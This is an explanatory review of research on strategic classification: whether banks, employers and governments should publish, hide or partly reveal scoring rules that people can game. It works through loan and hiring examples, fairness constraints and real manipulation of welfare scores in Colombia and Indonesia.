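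Even if secrecy stopped all gaming, it would not necessarily make a bank more accurate than a well-chosen published rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld cite a proof that the best published rule is as accurate as the best rule in a world without gaming. This is why the bank could publish a cut-off of 0.75 and still make no mistakes. The result assumes that everyone has the same costs and that the bank knows them. If applicants could add only 0.2 to their scores instead of 0.25, the published cut-off of 0.75 would wrongly exclude people who start between 0.5 and 0.55.

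When some applicants can game the score more easily than others, hiding the rule improves decisions if it stops the gaming. Suppose half of the applicants can add 0.25 to their scores and the other half only 0.15. With the best published cut-offs, from 0.65 to 0.75, the bank misjudges 5% of all applicants. If secrecy stopped all gaming, the bank could use a cut-off of 0.5 and misjudge nobody.

A hidden rule is hard to keep secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) finds that hiding a fixed rule can work well while people act alone, but the advantage disappears once they pool a small number of observations. The paper proposes publishing several rules and drawing one at random for each applicant, so that past decisions can't reveal which rule the next person will face. In tests on three datasets, an even mix of two rules was more accurate than the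 best single published rule when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. These tests also assume that gaming is equally hard for everyone and that the decision-maker knows how hard it is.

### Who bears the extra mistakes

These papers count mistakes over the whole population and don't compare social groups. Wang and colleagues' model separates talented applicants from others, but these types differ in ability and don't represent social groups. Ghalme and colleagues come closest to comparing groups, finding that hiding a rule harms borrowers with few connections more than others.

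The overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose half of the applicants in the first example learn from friends that the cut-off is 0.75, while the other half guess 0.74. The bank makes no mistakes about the first half and wrongly rejects 25% of the second. Its overall error rate is 12.5%, but all the mistakes fall on the less informed half.

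## Can revealing part of a rule work better than publishing or hiding it?

Revealing part of a rule can work better than publishing or hiding it, at least in constructed examples and simulations. A decision-maker that announces several possible rules, including the real one, can sometimes stop unqualified people from gaming while qualified people still pass. Whether this works depends on what people believe and how cautious they are. The two main designs also do not account for the gap between groups.

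### Announcing a few possible rules

Cohen and colleagues model people who already have beliefs about the rule, as job-seekers do after reading about other companies' interviews. Everyone has the same prior, a probability for each possible rule. The decision-maker has already fixed its rule and announces a set of rules that must include it. People discard every rule outside the set and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. They then make the change with the highest value of acceptance probability minus cost.

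In one of the paper's examples, a company hires on a test score, a job is worth 1, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.1. Half of the applicants are unqualified and start at 0, while the other half are qualified and start at 0.4. The real cut-off is 0.5, but applicants think it is 0.1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.1, and 0.7 with probability 0.7.

| The company announces | Unqualified applicants, starting at 0 | Qualified applicants, starting at 0.4 | Correct decisions |
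|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off is 0.5 | Raise score to 0.5, hired | Raise score to 0.5, hired | 50% |
| Nothing | Raise score to 0.7, hired | Raise score to 0.7, hired | 50% |
| The cut-off is 0.1 or 0.5 | Raise score to 0.1, rejected | Raise score to 0.5, hired | 100% |

After the third announcement, applicants give the lower cut-off a probability of 2/3. An unqualified applicant at 0 stops at 0.1, because she expects a net gain of 0.57 from reaching 0.1 and only 0.5 from reaching 0.5. A qualified applicant at 0.4 already passes the lower cut-off, but she moves up to 0.5 because the extra 0.1 makes her certain of the job. The announcement works only if applicants give the lower cut-off a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Below that range, unqualified applicants also aim for 0.5, and above it, qualified applicants stay at 0.4.

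The announcement is true, but it works by encouraging a mistaken guess. Unqualified applicants spend 0.1 on a score that is too low to get them in. In another of the paper's examples, scores run evenly from 0 to 2, people are qualified from 1.9 upwards and the real cut-off is 2. If the company publishes the cut-off, everyone above 1 gets in and 45% of decisions are wrong. If applicants are instead 90% sure that the cut-off is 1.8, the company can say nothing and make no mistakes. But everyone who starts between 0.9 and 1.8 raises their score to 1.8 and gets rejected. These people are 45% of all applicants, and they spend an average of 0.45 each.

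The company in the table could also have sorted everyone correctly by publishing a cut-off of 1.1, if its scores went that high. Nobody at 0 would put in 1.1 units of effort for a job worth 1. But qualified applicants would have to put in 0.7 units, compared with 0.1 under the partial announcement.

Cohen and colleagues also find that, for cut-offs at or above the level where people become qualified, publishing the cut-off always leads to the fewest wrongful rejections, whatever people believed beforehand. A partial announcement of the same cut-off can therefore improve accuracy only by reducing wrongful acceptances. Publishing suits a company that mainly worries about missing good applicants.

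### Announcing a range

Suppose people consider every cut-off in some range equally likely, and the company can announce a narrower range within it. If the announced range is less than 1 wide, anyone who tries at all aims for the top of it, because the added chance of acceptance from each further step outweighs the added effort.

In one example, people who score 0.6 or more before gaming are qualified, the real cut-off is 1.2, and applicants expect it to be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8. If the company publishes 1.2, everyone who starts above 0.2 gets in. If it announces "between 1.1 and 1.6", only people who start above 0.6 find it worth reaching 1.6, so the company makes no mistakes. But publishing a cut-off of 1.6 would have had the same effect and taken applicants the same effort, so vagueness is useful here only if the company can't change its cut-off.

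If the range is at least 1 wide, each step costs at least as much as the chance it adds, so nobody changes anything. The company could then set its cut-off at 0.6 and judge everyone correctly, at no cost to applicants. A published cut-off of 1.6 would be just as accurate, but qualified people who start below 1.6 would have to bear the cost of reaching it. The vague approach works only if people are already very unsure and stay that way, because in this model the company can narrow people's beliefs but not widen them.

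### Finding the best set to announce

Cohen and colleagues prove that choosing the best set is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, so no known method solves every case quickly. The difficulty comes from having to get the probabilities exactly right.

In their proof, people are qualified from 0 upwards, and the real cut-off is 2/3. Someone who starts at 0 has to spend 2/3 to pass, so the company wants applicants to give the real cut-off a probability of exactly 2/3. If the probability is higher, unqualified people try too, and if it is lower, some qualified people give up. Applicants start by giving the real cut-off a probability of 1/2 and divide the other 1/2 among decoys, which are cut-offs far too high for them to reach. The company must therefore announce the real cut-off along with decoys whose starting probabilities add up to exactly 1/4. Finding numbers in a list that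 add up to a given total is a standard hard problem.

Finding the best set of cut-offs to announce is much easier when people consider all the cut-offs equally likely, because then only the number of cut-offs in certain ranges matters. With 20 possible cut-offs, the company could announce 524,288 different sets that include the real one, but the paper's algorithm needs to examine at most 4,200 combinations.

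Applicants may also find it hard to work out their best response. For rules of arbitrary shape, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the number of rules, even with only two features. The problem is manageable when the rules are weighted sums of a few features.

Applicants could also learn from the company's choice of what to announce. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, people are qualified from 0.15, and applicants think the cut-off is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If it is 0.9, the company gets 85% of decisions right by publishing it and 75% by announcing both possible cut-offs. The paper gives the second figure as 50%, but its conclusion still holds. If the cut-off is 0.1, the company gets 85% right either way. An applicant who knows all this and hears both cut-offs can therefore infer that the real one is 0.1.

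The company also has to know what people believe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, and that different people may hold different beliefs.

### People who prepare for the worst

Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are cautious, so they don't need to know what people believe. Applicants in their model assign no probabilities to the announced rules, and they change their features only if the change guarantees acceptance under all of those rules and they consider it worthwhile.

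This changes which announcements work. If the company in the first example tells cautious applicants that the cut-off is 0.1 or 0.5, they all aim for 0.5 and the company hires everyone. Announcing 0.5 or 1.1 would work better. Applicants at 0 would then give up, and those at 0.4 would spend 0.7 to reach 1.1.

With more than one feature, the important question is which records pass every rule. If Γ is the announced set, the region accepted by every rule in it is

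P(Γ) = {x : h(x) = 1 for every h in Γ}.

Suppose a bank's real rule requires a repayment figure of at least 1. The bank announces that it will use either this rule or one that requires unused credit of at least 1. P(Γ) then contains only the records with both figures at 1 or more. As in the paper, the effort a change takes is the straight-line distance between the old and new records. Assume applicants are willing to move at most 0.5.

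| Starting record (repayment, unused credit) | If the bank publishes the real rule | If it announces both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | Spends 0.2, gets the loan | Would need 0.82, gives up, refused |
| 0.9, 0.7 | Spends 0.1, gets the loan | Spends 0.32, gets the loan |
| 1.2, 0.7 | Spends nothing, gets the loan | Spends 0.3, gets the loan |
| 1.2, 0.2 | Spends nothing, gets the loan | Would need 0.8, gives up, gets the loan anyway |

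Adding a rule to the set adds a condition, so the region can only shrink and the distance to it can only grow. A larger set therefore discourages some people from changing their records and makes others spend more, so the social burden of a fixed rule can only rise. Accuracy can rise or fall. Refusing the applicant in the first row raises it if she wouldn't have repaid and lowers it if she would.

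### Uncertainty about cut-offs, rules or weights

Hikri and Rosenfeld compare three kinds of ambiguity.

A decision-maker can publish the weights but give only a range for the cut-off. Cautious people then treat the strictest cut-off in the range as the real one. Applicants to the earlier bank can raise their apparent chance of repaying by up to 0.25. If the bank announces a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.75 and actually uses 0.6, cautious applicants who start at 0.5 or above get in, after raising their figures to 0.75 if they were lower. The bank accepts the same people as it would if it published 0.6 and gaming were two and a half times as hard. Publishing a range can reduce gaming, but it can't make the bank more accurate than its best cut-off would be if nobody gamed.

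A set can consist of **a few complete rules**, each with its own weights and cut-off, as in the loan table. The boundary between people who pass all of them and people who don't can have corners, even though each rule is a weighted sum. This can make decisions more accurate than any single weighted sum would, even without gaming. The previous section found that the best published rule matches the best rule without gaming, but that result compares single rules, so it doesn't limit what a set can achieve.

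The decision-maker can reveal only a range for each weight. A cautious applicant then counts each positive feature at its lowest weight and each negative one at its highest. Suppose a bank reveals that repayment counts between 0.8 and 1.2, unused credit counts between 0.2 and 0.8, and the cut-off is 1. An applicant with 1 for repayment and 0.5 for unused credit scores 1.25 under the bank's usual weights of 1 and 0.5. But she can be sure of only 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so she may spend money to improve a record that already passes.

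Ranges might also direct effort towards useful changes, although the paper doesn't study this. For applicants with above-average unused credit, the lowest weight in the range determines what another unused card is worth. If the bank announced a weight between 0 and 1 for unused credit, these applicants could not be sure that another card would help at all. A narrow range for repayment would still give them a reason to pay their bills on time.

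### Results on artificial and real data

Hikri and Rosenfeld first tested several complete rules on artificial data with two features. They measured accuracy after simulated people had responded.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training that ignores gaming | 62.9% |
| Standard strategic training, with one published rule | 88.4% |
| Two announced rules | 94.5% |
| Three announced rules | 99.2% |

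When three rules are announced, the one in use is the same rule that training produces when it ignores gaming. On its own, this rule wrongly accepts many people because they game it. The other two rules, which are decoys, stop most of this gaming, and the social burden is much lower than under the standard method.

The data suit the method unusually well, because the researchers used three straight lines to define who was qualified. Three rules could therefore reproduce the pattern almost exactly. In a further test on artificial data with two to five features, accuracy generally rose as the number of rules increased from one to seven, while the social burden first fell and then rose moderately.

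For a more realistic test, the researchers used US census records from Alabama to predict whether people had jobs. Each run used 9,000 people, about half of them employed, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They announced ranges of weights and varied how wide the ranges could be.

With very narrow ranges, their method did no better than standard strategic training. As they allowed wider ranges, accuracy rose and then levelled off at an intermediate width. Beyond that width, training produced ranges narrower than the limit.

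They compared this with training a rule for full publication and adding ranges around its weights afterwards. That approach's accuracy soon fell to 50%, probably because a rule trained for publication has a high cut-off, set on the expectation that qualified people will raise their scores. When the ranges make those people give up trying, the decision-maker rejects them. An agency that becomes vaguer about an existing rule may therefore have to retrain it.

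The experiment uses real records but simulated responses. The features include age, citizenship and military service, which people can't adjust to suit a rule. Nobody has tested whether real applicants prepare for the worst case. The experiment shows that a computer can choose a rule and a set of decoys together, but it doesn't show that a lender would get similar gains.

### A legal limit on vagueness

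If a decision-maker could announce anything, it could stop people from responding at all. For example, it could announce that it will use either its real rule or the opposite rule. No record passes both, so cautious people would do nothing. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore propose that a regulator limit the ambiguity and let the decision-maker choose within that limit.

The regulator could set the limit as a maximum number of rules or a maximum width for the ranges. A limit of 0.6 on the width of each range would let a bank be vague about every weight at once, but a limit of 0.6 on the total width would force it to choose which weights to be vague about.

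The regulator could also require the decoys to resemble the real rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld's training method penalises decoys that conflict with the real rule, so that preparing for a decoy also raises a person's real score. The two rules in the loan table would narrowly fail this test, because extra unused credit doesn't help an applicant whom the bank judges only on repayment.

A tighter limit lowers the burden on applicants if the rule stays the same, but the decision-maker may respond with a stricter rule. In the artificial data, the standard method with no ambiguity imposed a very high burden, while three announced rules imposed a low one. A regulator would need to look at the resulting burden as well as how much the decision-maker reveals.

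### Randomness in the decision

Avasarala and colleagues model noise by giving applicants an inaccurate description of a fixed rule. A decision-maker can instead publish the exact odds of acceptance for every record and accept applicants at random according to those odds.

Braverman and Garg show why accepting some people at random can help. In their example, half of the people have a low record and are unqualified, and the other half have a high record and are qualified. Changing a low record to a high one costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. Under any fixed, published rule, either everyone gets in or nobody does, so half of the decisions are wrong. If the decision-maker instead accepts every high record and a random half of the low ones, changing a low record raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5. That gain is worth no more than the change costs, so nobody makes it, and 75% of decisions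 are correct.

They also prove that, under mild assumptions about costs, accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming is highest under some rule where the odds of acceptance rise so slowly that nobody has a reason to change anything.

This kind of rule could also remove the gap that comes from unequal costs. In the earlier bank example, applicants are qualified from 0.5 upwards and start evenly spread from 0 to 1. Suppose half of them can raise their figures by up to 0.25, and the other half, whose costs are twice as high, by up to 0.125. The best published cut-offs, from 0.625 to 0.75, misjudge 6.25% of all applicants. At 0.75, everyone misjudged is a qualified applicant in the higher-cost group.

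The bank could instead let the chance of a loan rise steadily from 0 at a figure of 0.375 to 1 at 0.625. Nobody in either group would then gain by changing anything, so nobody would spend anything. The bank would still misjudge 6.25% of applicants, but the share would be the same in each group. The drawback is that luck would decide some cases. A qualified applicant at 0.55 would get the loan only 70% of the time, and an unqualified one at 0.45 would get it 30% of the time.

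Braverman and Garg point out that the law may rule out randomising by requiring the same outcome for applicants with identical records. The bank also has a reason to break its promise to randomise, because once people have left their records alone, it could secretly use a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and make no mistakes. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. Noise in the records avoids this problem. In their two-record example, if half of the people with low records appear to have high ones, a fixed rule is also correct 75% of the time.

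Geary and Gouk propose publishing several rules and drawing one for each applicant. Hikri and Rosenfeld's design also announces a set of rules, but Geary and Gouk's applicants know the odds of each rule being drawn, and each applicant gets a new draw. Hikri and Rosenfeld apply one rule to everyone, so applicants could work out which one it is from earlier results and ignore the decoys.

### What this could mean for the higher-cost group

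Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Hikri and Rosenfeld measure gaps between groups. Cohen and colleagues call this an important open question, because groups can differ in both their costs and their beliefs about the rule.

Their own example shows how much costs can matter. Suppose the company again announces that its cut-off is 0.1 or 0.5, but raising a score costs some applicants four times as much. A qualified applicant in this group with a score of 0.4 would have to spend 0.4 to be certain of the job, which would leave her 0.6. She believes she has a 2/3 chance if she keeps her score, so she does, and the company rejects her. If the company had published the cut-off, she would have spent the 0.4 and got the job. For this group, publishing leads to no mistakes, while the partial announcement gets half of the decisions wrong. For the lower-cost group, the results are reversed. Publishing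 becomes better for the higher-cost group when its costs are more than about 3.3 times those of the lower-cost group.

Cautious applicants show a similar pattern. In the loan table, suppose any change costs people in the higher-cost group twice as much, so they will move at most 0.25. The applicant with figures of 0.9 and 0.7 needs to move 0.1 if the bank publishes its rule, so she gets the loan whichever group she is in. If the bank announces both rules, she needs to move 0.32. She still moves that far if she is in the lower-cost group, but in the higher-cost group she gives up and the bank refuses her.

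However, lower-cost applicants waste more effort. The one with figures of 1.2 and 0.7 already has a good enough record but spends 0.3 to be safe. A higher-cost applicant with the same record can't do this, so does nothing and gets the loan anyway. The utility gap could therefore shrink while the gap in who gets loans grows.

When one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, as in Milli and colleagues' model, the gap in social burden grows in proportion to the burden. Adding decoys to a fixed rule can therefore widen the gap but never narrow it. Retraining the rule along with the decoys could narrow it, since the burden sometimes fell in Hikri and Rosenfeld's simulations.

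These calculations assume that both groups take the decoys equally seriously. If lower-cost applicants hear from friends that the bank looks only at repayment, one with figures of 0.8 and 0.2 spends 0.2 and gets the loan. A higher-cost applicant with the same figures who has heard only the official announcement gives up, although she would have spent 0.2 if she had known it was enough.

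## Should people be told how a rule is adjusted for fairness?

People need to know about a fairness adjustment if it changes the score they have to reach. Hiding the adjustment can keep the gap between groups smaller, but in the example below, the gap is smaller because the bank turns down qualified people from both groups. The bank could also publish a list of adjustments it might be making, but this helps only until people work out which one it uses.

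### What a fairness constraint requires

A fairness constraint is a condition that a rule must meet across groups. Under equal acceptance rates ("demographic parity" in the technical papers), the bank accepts the same share of each group. Under equal error rates ("equalized odds"), it accepts the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants and the same share of each group's applicants who are not creditworthy. Equal opportunity is a weaker constraint that requires equal rates only for creditworthy applicants.

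According to *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023), the best rule under equal acceptance rates or equal opportunity has a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid. These constraints can also reduce profit. In a case study of US credit scores in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), a lender with one cut-off for all races earns 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equal error rates and 69.8% under equal acceptance rates.

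A lender usually can't meet every fairness constraint at once. As Penn and Patty explain, if one group has a larger share of qualified people, equal error rates generally conflict with predictive parity, which requires that accepted people in each group are equally likely to be qualified. Because different constraints lead to different cut-offs, an applicant who hears only that the lender "adjusts for fairness" doesn't know what score she needs.

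### How people's responses can undo a constraint

Banks often check a fairness constraint on records from before people respond to the rule. In *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) show that a rule designed to be fair can leave a wider gap between groups than an ordinary rule, once people have responded to each. They call this fairness reversal. Their main model applies one rule to everybody and doesn't use group membership.

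Suppose a hypothetical bank has 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Applicants who score 60 or more before any gaming will repay, and the others won't. Everyone can raise their score by up to 10 points through gaming, so gaming is equally easy for both groups.

| Starting score | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 30 | 25 |
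| 60 to 69 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 to 59 | 10 | 25 |
| Below 50 | 30 | 40 |

The ordinary cut-off is 60. To bring the acceptance rates closer together, the bank raises it to 70.

| Cut-off | Who responds | Advantaged group accepted | Disadvantaged group accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| 70 | Nobody | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 60 | Everyone who can reach it | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 70 | Everyone who can reach it | 60 | 35 | 25 |

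The reversal happens in four steps:

1. The higher cut-off shuts out people with scores in the sixties, most of whom belong to the advantaged group. The gap falls from 25 to 5.
2. These people are just below the new cut-off, so they are the ones who can game their way back in.
3. They do so, and the gap returns to 25.
4. Under the ordinary cut-off, the people who can game their way in have scores in the fifties, and most of them are disadvantaged. The gap there falls to 10.

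After people respond, the cut-off of 70 also becomes the more accurate rule. It admits exactly the 95 people who will repay, while the cut-off of 60 admits those 95 and another 35 who won't.

Estornell and colleagues prove that whenever a rule with one feature is made fairer by making it stricter, gaming can leave it with a wider gap than the ordinary rule. Gaming works like lowering the cut-off by the number of points people can add. If they can add enough, everyone gets in under either rule and the gap is zero. The stricter rule takes more gaming to reach that point, so for some amount of gaming its gap is still wide while the ordinary rule's is closing. The proof doesn't show that the amount of gaming in any real population falls in that range.

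They also tested the idea on five public datasets, with simulated responses. On census data about income, an ordinary rule accepted 63% of men and 45% of women, while the fair version accepted 42% and 39%. The fair version narrowed the gap mostly by rejecting more men, and for some amounts of gaming it became less fair than the ordinary rule. On data about law students, the fair version narrowed the gap mostly by accepting more non-white students, 51% instead of 35%, and it stayed fairer than the ordinary rule over a broad range of gaming.

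Reversals were common but not universal. They were more frequent when the designers gave fairness a moderate weight against accuracy than a very high one. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, found few reversals in data on reoffending when the rule used several features.

### Publishing, hiding or listing the constraint

Suppose the bank uses the cut-off of 70 but applicants still think it is 60. Those in the sixties do nothing, because they believe they already pass. Those in the fifties raise their scores to 60, and the bank refuses them too. The gap stays at 5, as the bank intended, but this is levelling down again, because the bank now turns away 40 people who would have repaid (30 advantaged and 10 disadvantaged), and 35 others have spent effort for nothing.

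Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, describe this choice as a dilemma and propose a middle way. The decision-maker publishes a list of constraints it might be using, such as none, equal acceptance rates, predictive parity and equal error rates, and keeps the real one secret. People start with a probability for each constraint on the list. In each round they make the change with the best expected result, receive a decision and update their beliefs:

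new belief in m ∝ old belief in m × P(decision | m)^η.

Here m is one of the listed constraints, P(decision | m) is how likely the decision would be if m were the real constraint, and η is the update rate, which sets how strongly people react to each decision. The beliefs are then rescaled to add to 1.

The paper states four theorems. In the first, welfare is the number of qualified people accepted, and in the fourth it is that number minus the cost of the changes people make.

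1. Hiding the constraint leads to lower welfare than publishing it.
2. If people can choose from a list and the constraints on it lead to distinguishable decisions, their beliefs converge on the real one.
3. The expected gap between groups is smaller with a list than with publication.
4. Expected welfare is higher with a list than with secrecy.

### Do the theorems support partial secrecy?

Lv and colleagues give fairness reversal as their reason not to publish. But they assume a separate cut-off for each group, while the main result by Estornell and colleagues concerns a single rule. Published group cut-offs don't have to cause a reversal. If the bank above publishes a cut-off of 70 for the advantaged group and 60 for the disadvantaged group, 60 people from each group get loans after responding. The acceptance rates are then equal, although they would have been 30% and 35% if nobody had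 responded. But this means lending to 25 disadvantaged applicants who won't repay.

The first theorem is plausible, but its proof has a gap. People who don't know their group's cut-off all aim for the same one, which is too low for the advantaged group and higher than necessary for the disadvantaged group. The proof counts qualified people in both groups as wrongly refused. But a disadvantaged applicant who raises her score to 60 when 55 would have been enough still gets the loan. Disadvantaged applicants miss out only if the higher target makes them give up, and in the proof nobody gives up.

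The second and third theorems pull against each other. Once people are nearly certain which constraint is real, they behave as if the bank had published it, so the gap should approach the gap under publication. The proof of the third theorem instead puts a limit on the risk of reversal after T rounds:

risk ≤ exp(−T(θA − θB)²/(8σ²)) + C/(ηT),

where θA and θB are the groups' cut-offs, σ is the noise and C is a constant. This limit shrinks towards zero as people learn, while the paper says the risk under publication stays constant. Both can't be true of people who end up with the same knowledge. The limit also concerns the chance of a reversal, but the theorem is about the size of the gap.

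If the bank publishes a list of possible rules, applicants may quickly work out which one it uses. Suppose it announces that the cut-off is either 60 for everyone, or 70 for advantaged applicants and 60 for disadvantaged ones. An advantaged applicant who scores 60 and is refused then knows that her cut-off is 70. If she tells her friends, they will know the rule before they apply.

The fourth theorem compares people who learn from decisions with people who don't. Under secrecy, the model's applicants keep assuming a single cut-off no matter how often the bank refuses them. Real applicants would probably learn something from refusals in either case, so part of the advantage of a list comes from this assumption.

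### What the simulations found

Lv and colleagues tested the three options on four datasets: credit card defaults, incomes in census records, diabetes risk and simulated mobile payments. The groups were men and women in the first three datasets. All options used the same kind of linear rule and the same measure of cost, and simulated people responded for up to 40 rounds.

On all four datasets, the list produced a clearly smaller gap in acceptance rates than publication did, and the smallest gap in error rates of any option. Welfare rose over the rounds and was at least as high as under publication, often higher. However, the paper's tests of different update rates show what happens as people learn more.

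| Update rate η | Acceptance gap, round 5 | Acceptance gap, round 40 | Welfare, round 5 | Welfare, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.545 | 0.573 |
| 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.192 | 0.550 | 0.581 |
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.553 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.561 | 0.597 |

The gap and welfare both grow with each increase in people's knowledge of the constraint, whether they have more rounds or react more strongly to each decision. The gap in error rates also grows, rising from 0.170 to 0.194 at the slowest rate. When people know less about the constraint, the gap is smaller but fewer qualified people get in. Lv and colleagues recommend the middle rates as the best balance, but the table shows a trade-off with no best point.

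The main runs used an update rate of 0.002, a fifth of the lowest rate in the table. At that rate people would hardly learn. Suppose there are four possible constraints, people start out thinking each equally likely, and every decision is ten times as likely under the real constraint as under the others. After 40 rounds, the formula puts their belief in the real one at only 0.29. With a rate of 0.01 it would be 0.46, and with 0.5 it would be almost 1. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that beliefs quickly settled on the real constraint. If the main runs did follow the formula, their small gaps come from people who remained almost as uncertain as they were at the start.

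Forty rounds is also far more than most people get. Someone who applied for one loan a year would need 40 years, and the bank would have to keep the same rule throughout. People who apply only once or twice act on their first guess, so the gain in welfare has little time to appear. If applicants pool their results, they learn faster, but the gap stays smaller for less time. The experiments used real records for three of the datasets, but nobody observed how real applicants interpret a list of fairness constraints.

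### Choosing a constraint that holds after people respond

A decision-maker could instead publish its cut-offs and choose them so that the constraint holds after people respond, as the pair of 70 and 60 does. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares firms that do this with firms that ignore responses. In the paper's model, people choose between gaming, which is easier, and real improvement, which raises scores more.

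A lower cut-off can discourage improvement. Suppose people in the bank example can also add up to 20 points by becoming more reliable borrowers, which is harder than gaming. If the disadvantaged group's cut-off is 70, its 25 members with scores in the fifties have to improve to qualify. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 60 for the group, they can qualify by gaming, and only people with scores in the forties still have a reason to improve. If there are fewer than 25 of those people, the group improves less overall.

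Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find this effect in simulations based on the credit scores of black and white Americans. When a firm ignored how applicants would respond to its rule, fairness constraints led it to lower the cut-off for black applicants, and fewer of them ended up qualified than with no constraint. A firm that anticipated these responses lowered the cut-off less and preserved more of the incentive to improve. The simulations assume that both groups have the same costs.

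Keeping the lower cut-off secret would be a poor way to preserve that incentive. If disadvantaged applicants believed that their cut-off was still 70, those scoring in the fifties would improve, but those in the forties would give up, even though they could reach the actual cut-off of 60.

Fairness constraints can also change who games a rule. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, model unqualified people who can pay to imitate qualified ones, as when a student hires someone to take an exam. When each group's cut-off is published, a constraint can increase gaming in both groups, reduce it in both, or increase it in one and reduce it in the other. In their simulations with US credit scores, constraints usually encouraged one group to game and discouraged the other. When gaming was very expensive, requiring equal acceptance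 rates encouraged it among both black and Hispanic applicants.

As with the fairness tests discussed earlier, a rule can meet a standard fairness constraint without reducing the difference in how much effort groups need to be accepted. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) also examines this problem.

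## What happened when real scoring rules became known?

When people learned how a real scoring rule worked, some changed the facts or the records behind their scores, but the scale varied widely. In Colombia, about three million people seem to have received altered poverty scores, and the clearest signs of cheating appeared once officials had the formula. In Indonesia, households reported owning fewer televisions in a survey but kept buying them. In Texas, only a small share of students changed schools to qualify for a university place.

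Only the two Texas studies below measured which social groups gained. Gaming slightly reduced minority students' share of the guaranteed places, but the clarity of the rule brought more students from poor schools into the state's leading universities.

### Changing the record or changing the facts

Colombia's government uses a scoring system called SISBEN to decide which households get subsidised benefits. It began in the 1990s as a door-to-door census of poorer neighbourhoods. Interviewers asked about housing, utilities, schooling, family members and earnings, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

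*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) uses the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, the distribution of scores showed no clear jump at the cut-off of 47. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the jump grew over the following years.

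Most of the cheating seems to have happened in the recorded answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the answers, they usually got the score on file, so officials had rarely just typed in a lower number. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with the same schooling, earnings, possessions and score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey.

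Two other changes could have produced the jump. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but household surveys from 1997 and 2003 show no jump when scored with the same formula. People were also gradually learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview. The effect of this learning is harder to separate from that of the formula's release because both happened at about the same time.

Camacho and Conover explain the cheating with a model of a politician who wants votes. The politician can lower the scores of a share p of the people above the cut-off. This wins votes, but the risk of exposure rises with the amount of cheating, so the cost is (c/2) × p². The best choice is

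p = B(1 − F)/c,

where B is the value to the politician of the votes that benefits can win, F is the share of people who already score 47 or less, and c measures how difficult and risky it is to cheat. The formula has the same form as the applicant's change of w/a in the loan example, except that the politician bears the cost and the applicant gets the benefit. Knowing the formula lowers c, because officials can then work out which answers produce a score below 47. B is higher when an election is close.

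The records fit this account. The jump was about 0.18 standard deviations larger in places where the previous mayoral election had been one standard deviation closer, but only for interviews in the six months before an election. It was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or more newspaper readers, where cheating was presumably riskier.

In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that the three million altered scores equaled about a third of the number of people who should have qualified, and that the cheating cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They measured total gaming and compared municipalities, but did not measure a gap between groups of applicants. They point out that the cheating may even have done some good if the people with lowered scores were truly in need, but that it took money from poorer people if the recipients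 got benefits through political connections.

Municipalities behaved strategically before 1997 even though officials did not have the formula. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held far more interviews just before elections. The government kept the formula secret for the second census, which began in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that found individuals manipulating that census too. According to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, a later redesign began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases. Such checks make it harder to lie whether or not people know the formula.

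An experiment in Indonesia separated false answers from real changes in what people own. The government was running a census of 25 million households to decide who should get help, and in randomly selected provinces it added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards. A new question hints at what the government may count but doesn't reveal how much weight it will give the answer.

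Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues found in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* that households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) put the shortfall at 16% in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. The shortfall later faded. Television sales did not change, and neither did reported or actual SIM card ownership. The sample contained 297,276 households in 34 provinces, according to *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

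Some people were therefore willing to hide a television, but there is no sign that people gave one up to look poorer. Lying to an interviewer is easy, while a household that gives up its television loses the use of it every day. These results are averages over all households, so they are better evidence about total gaming than about gaps between groups. Richer households have more to hide, but poorer ones may have more to lose by telling the truth, so the averages do not show which gained.

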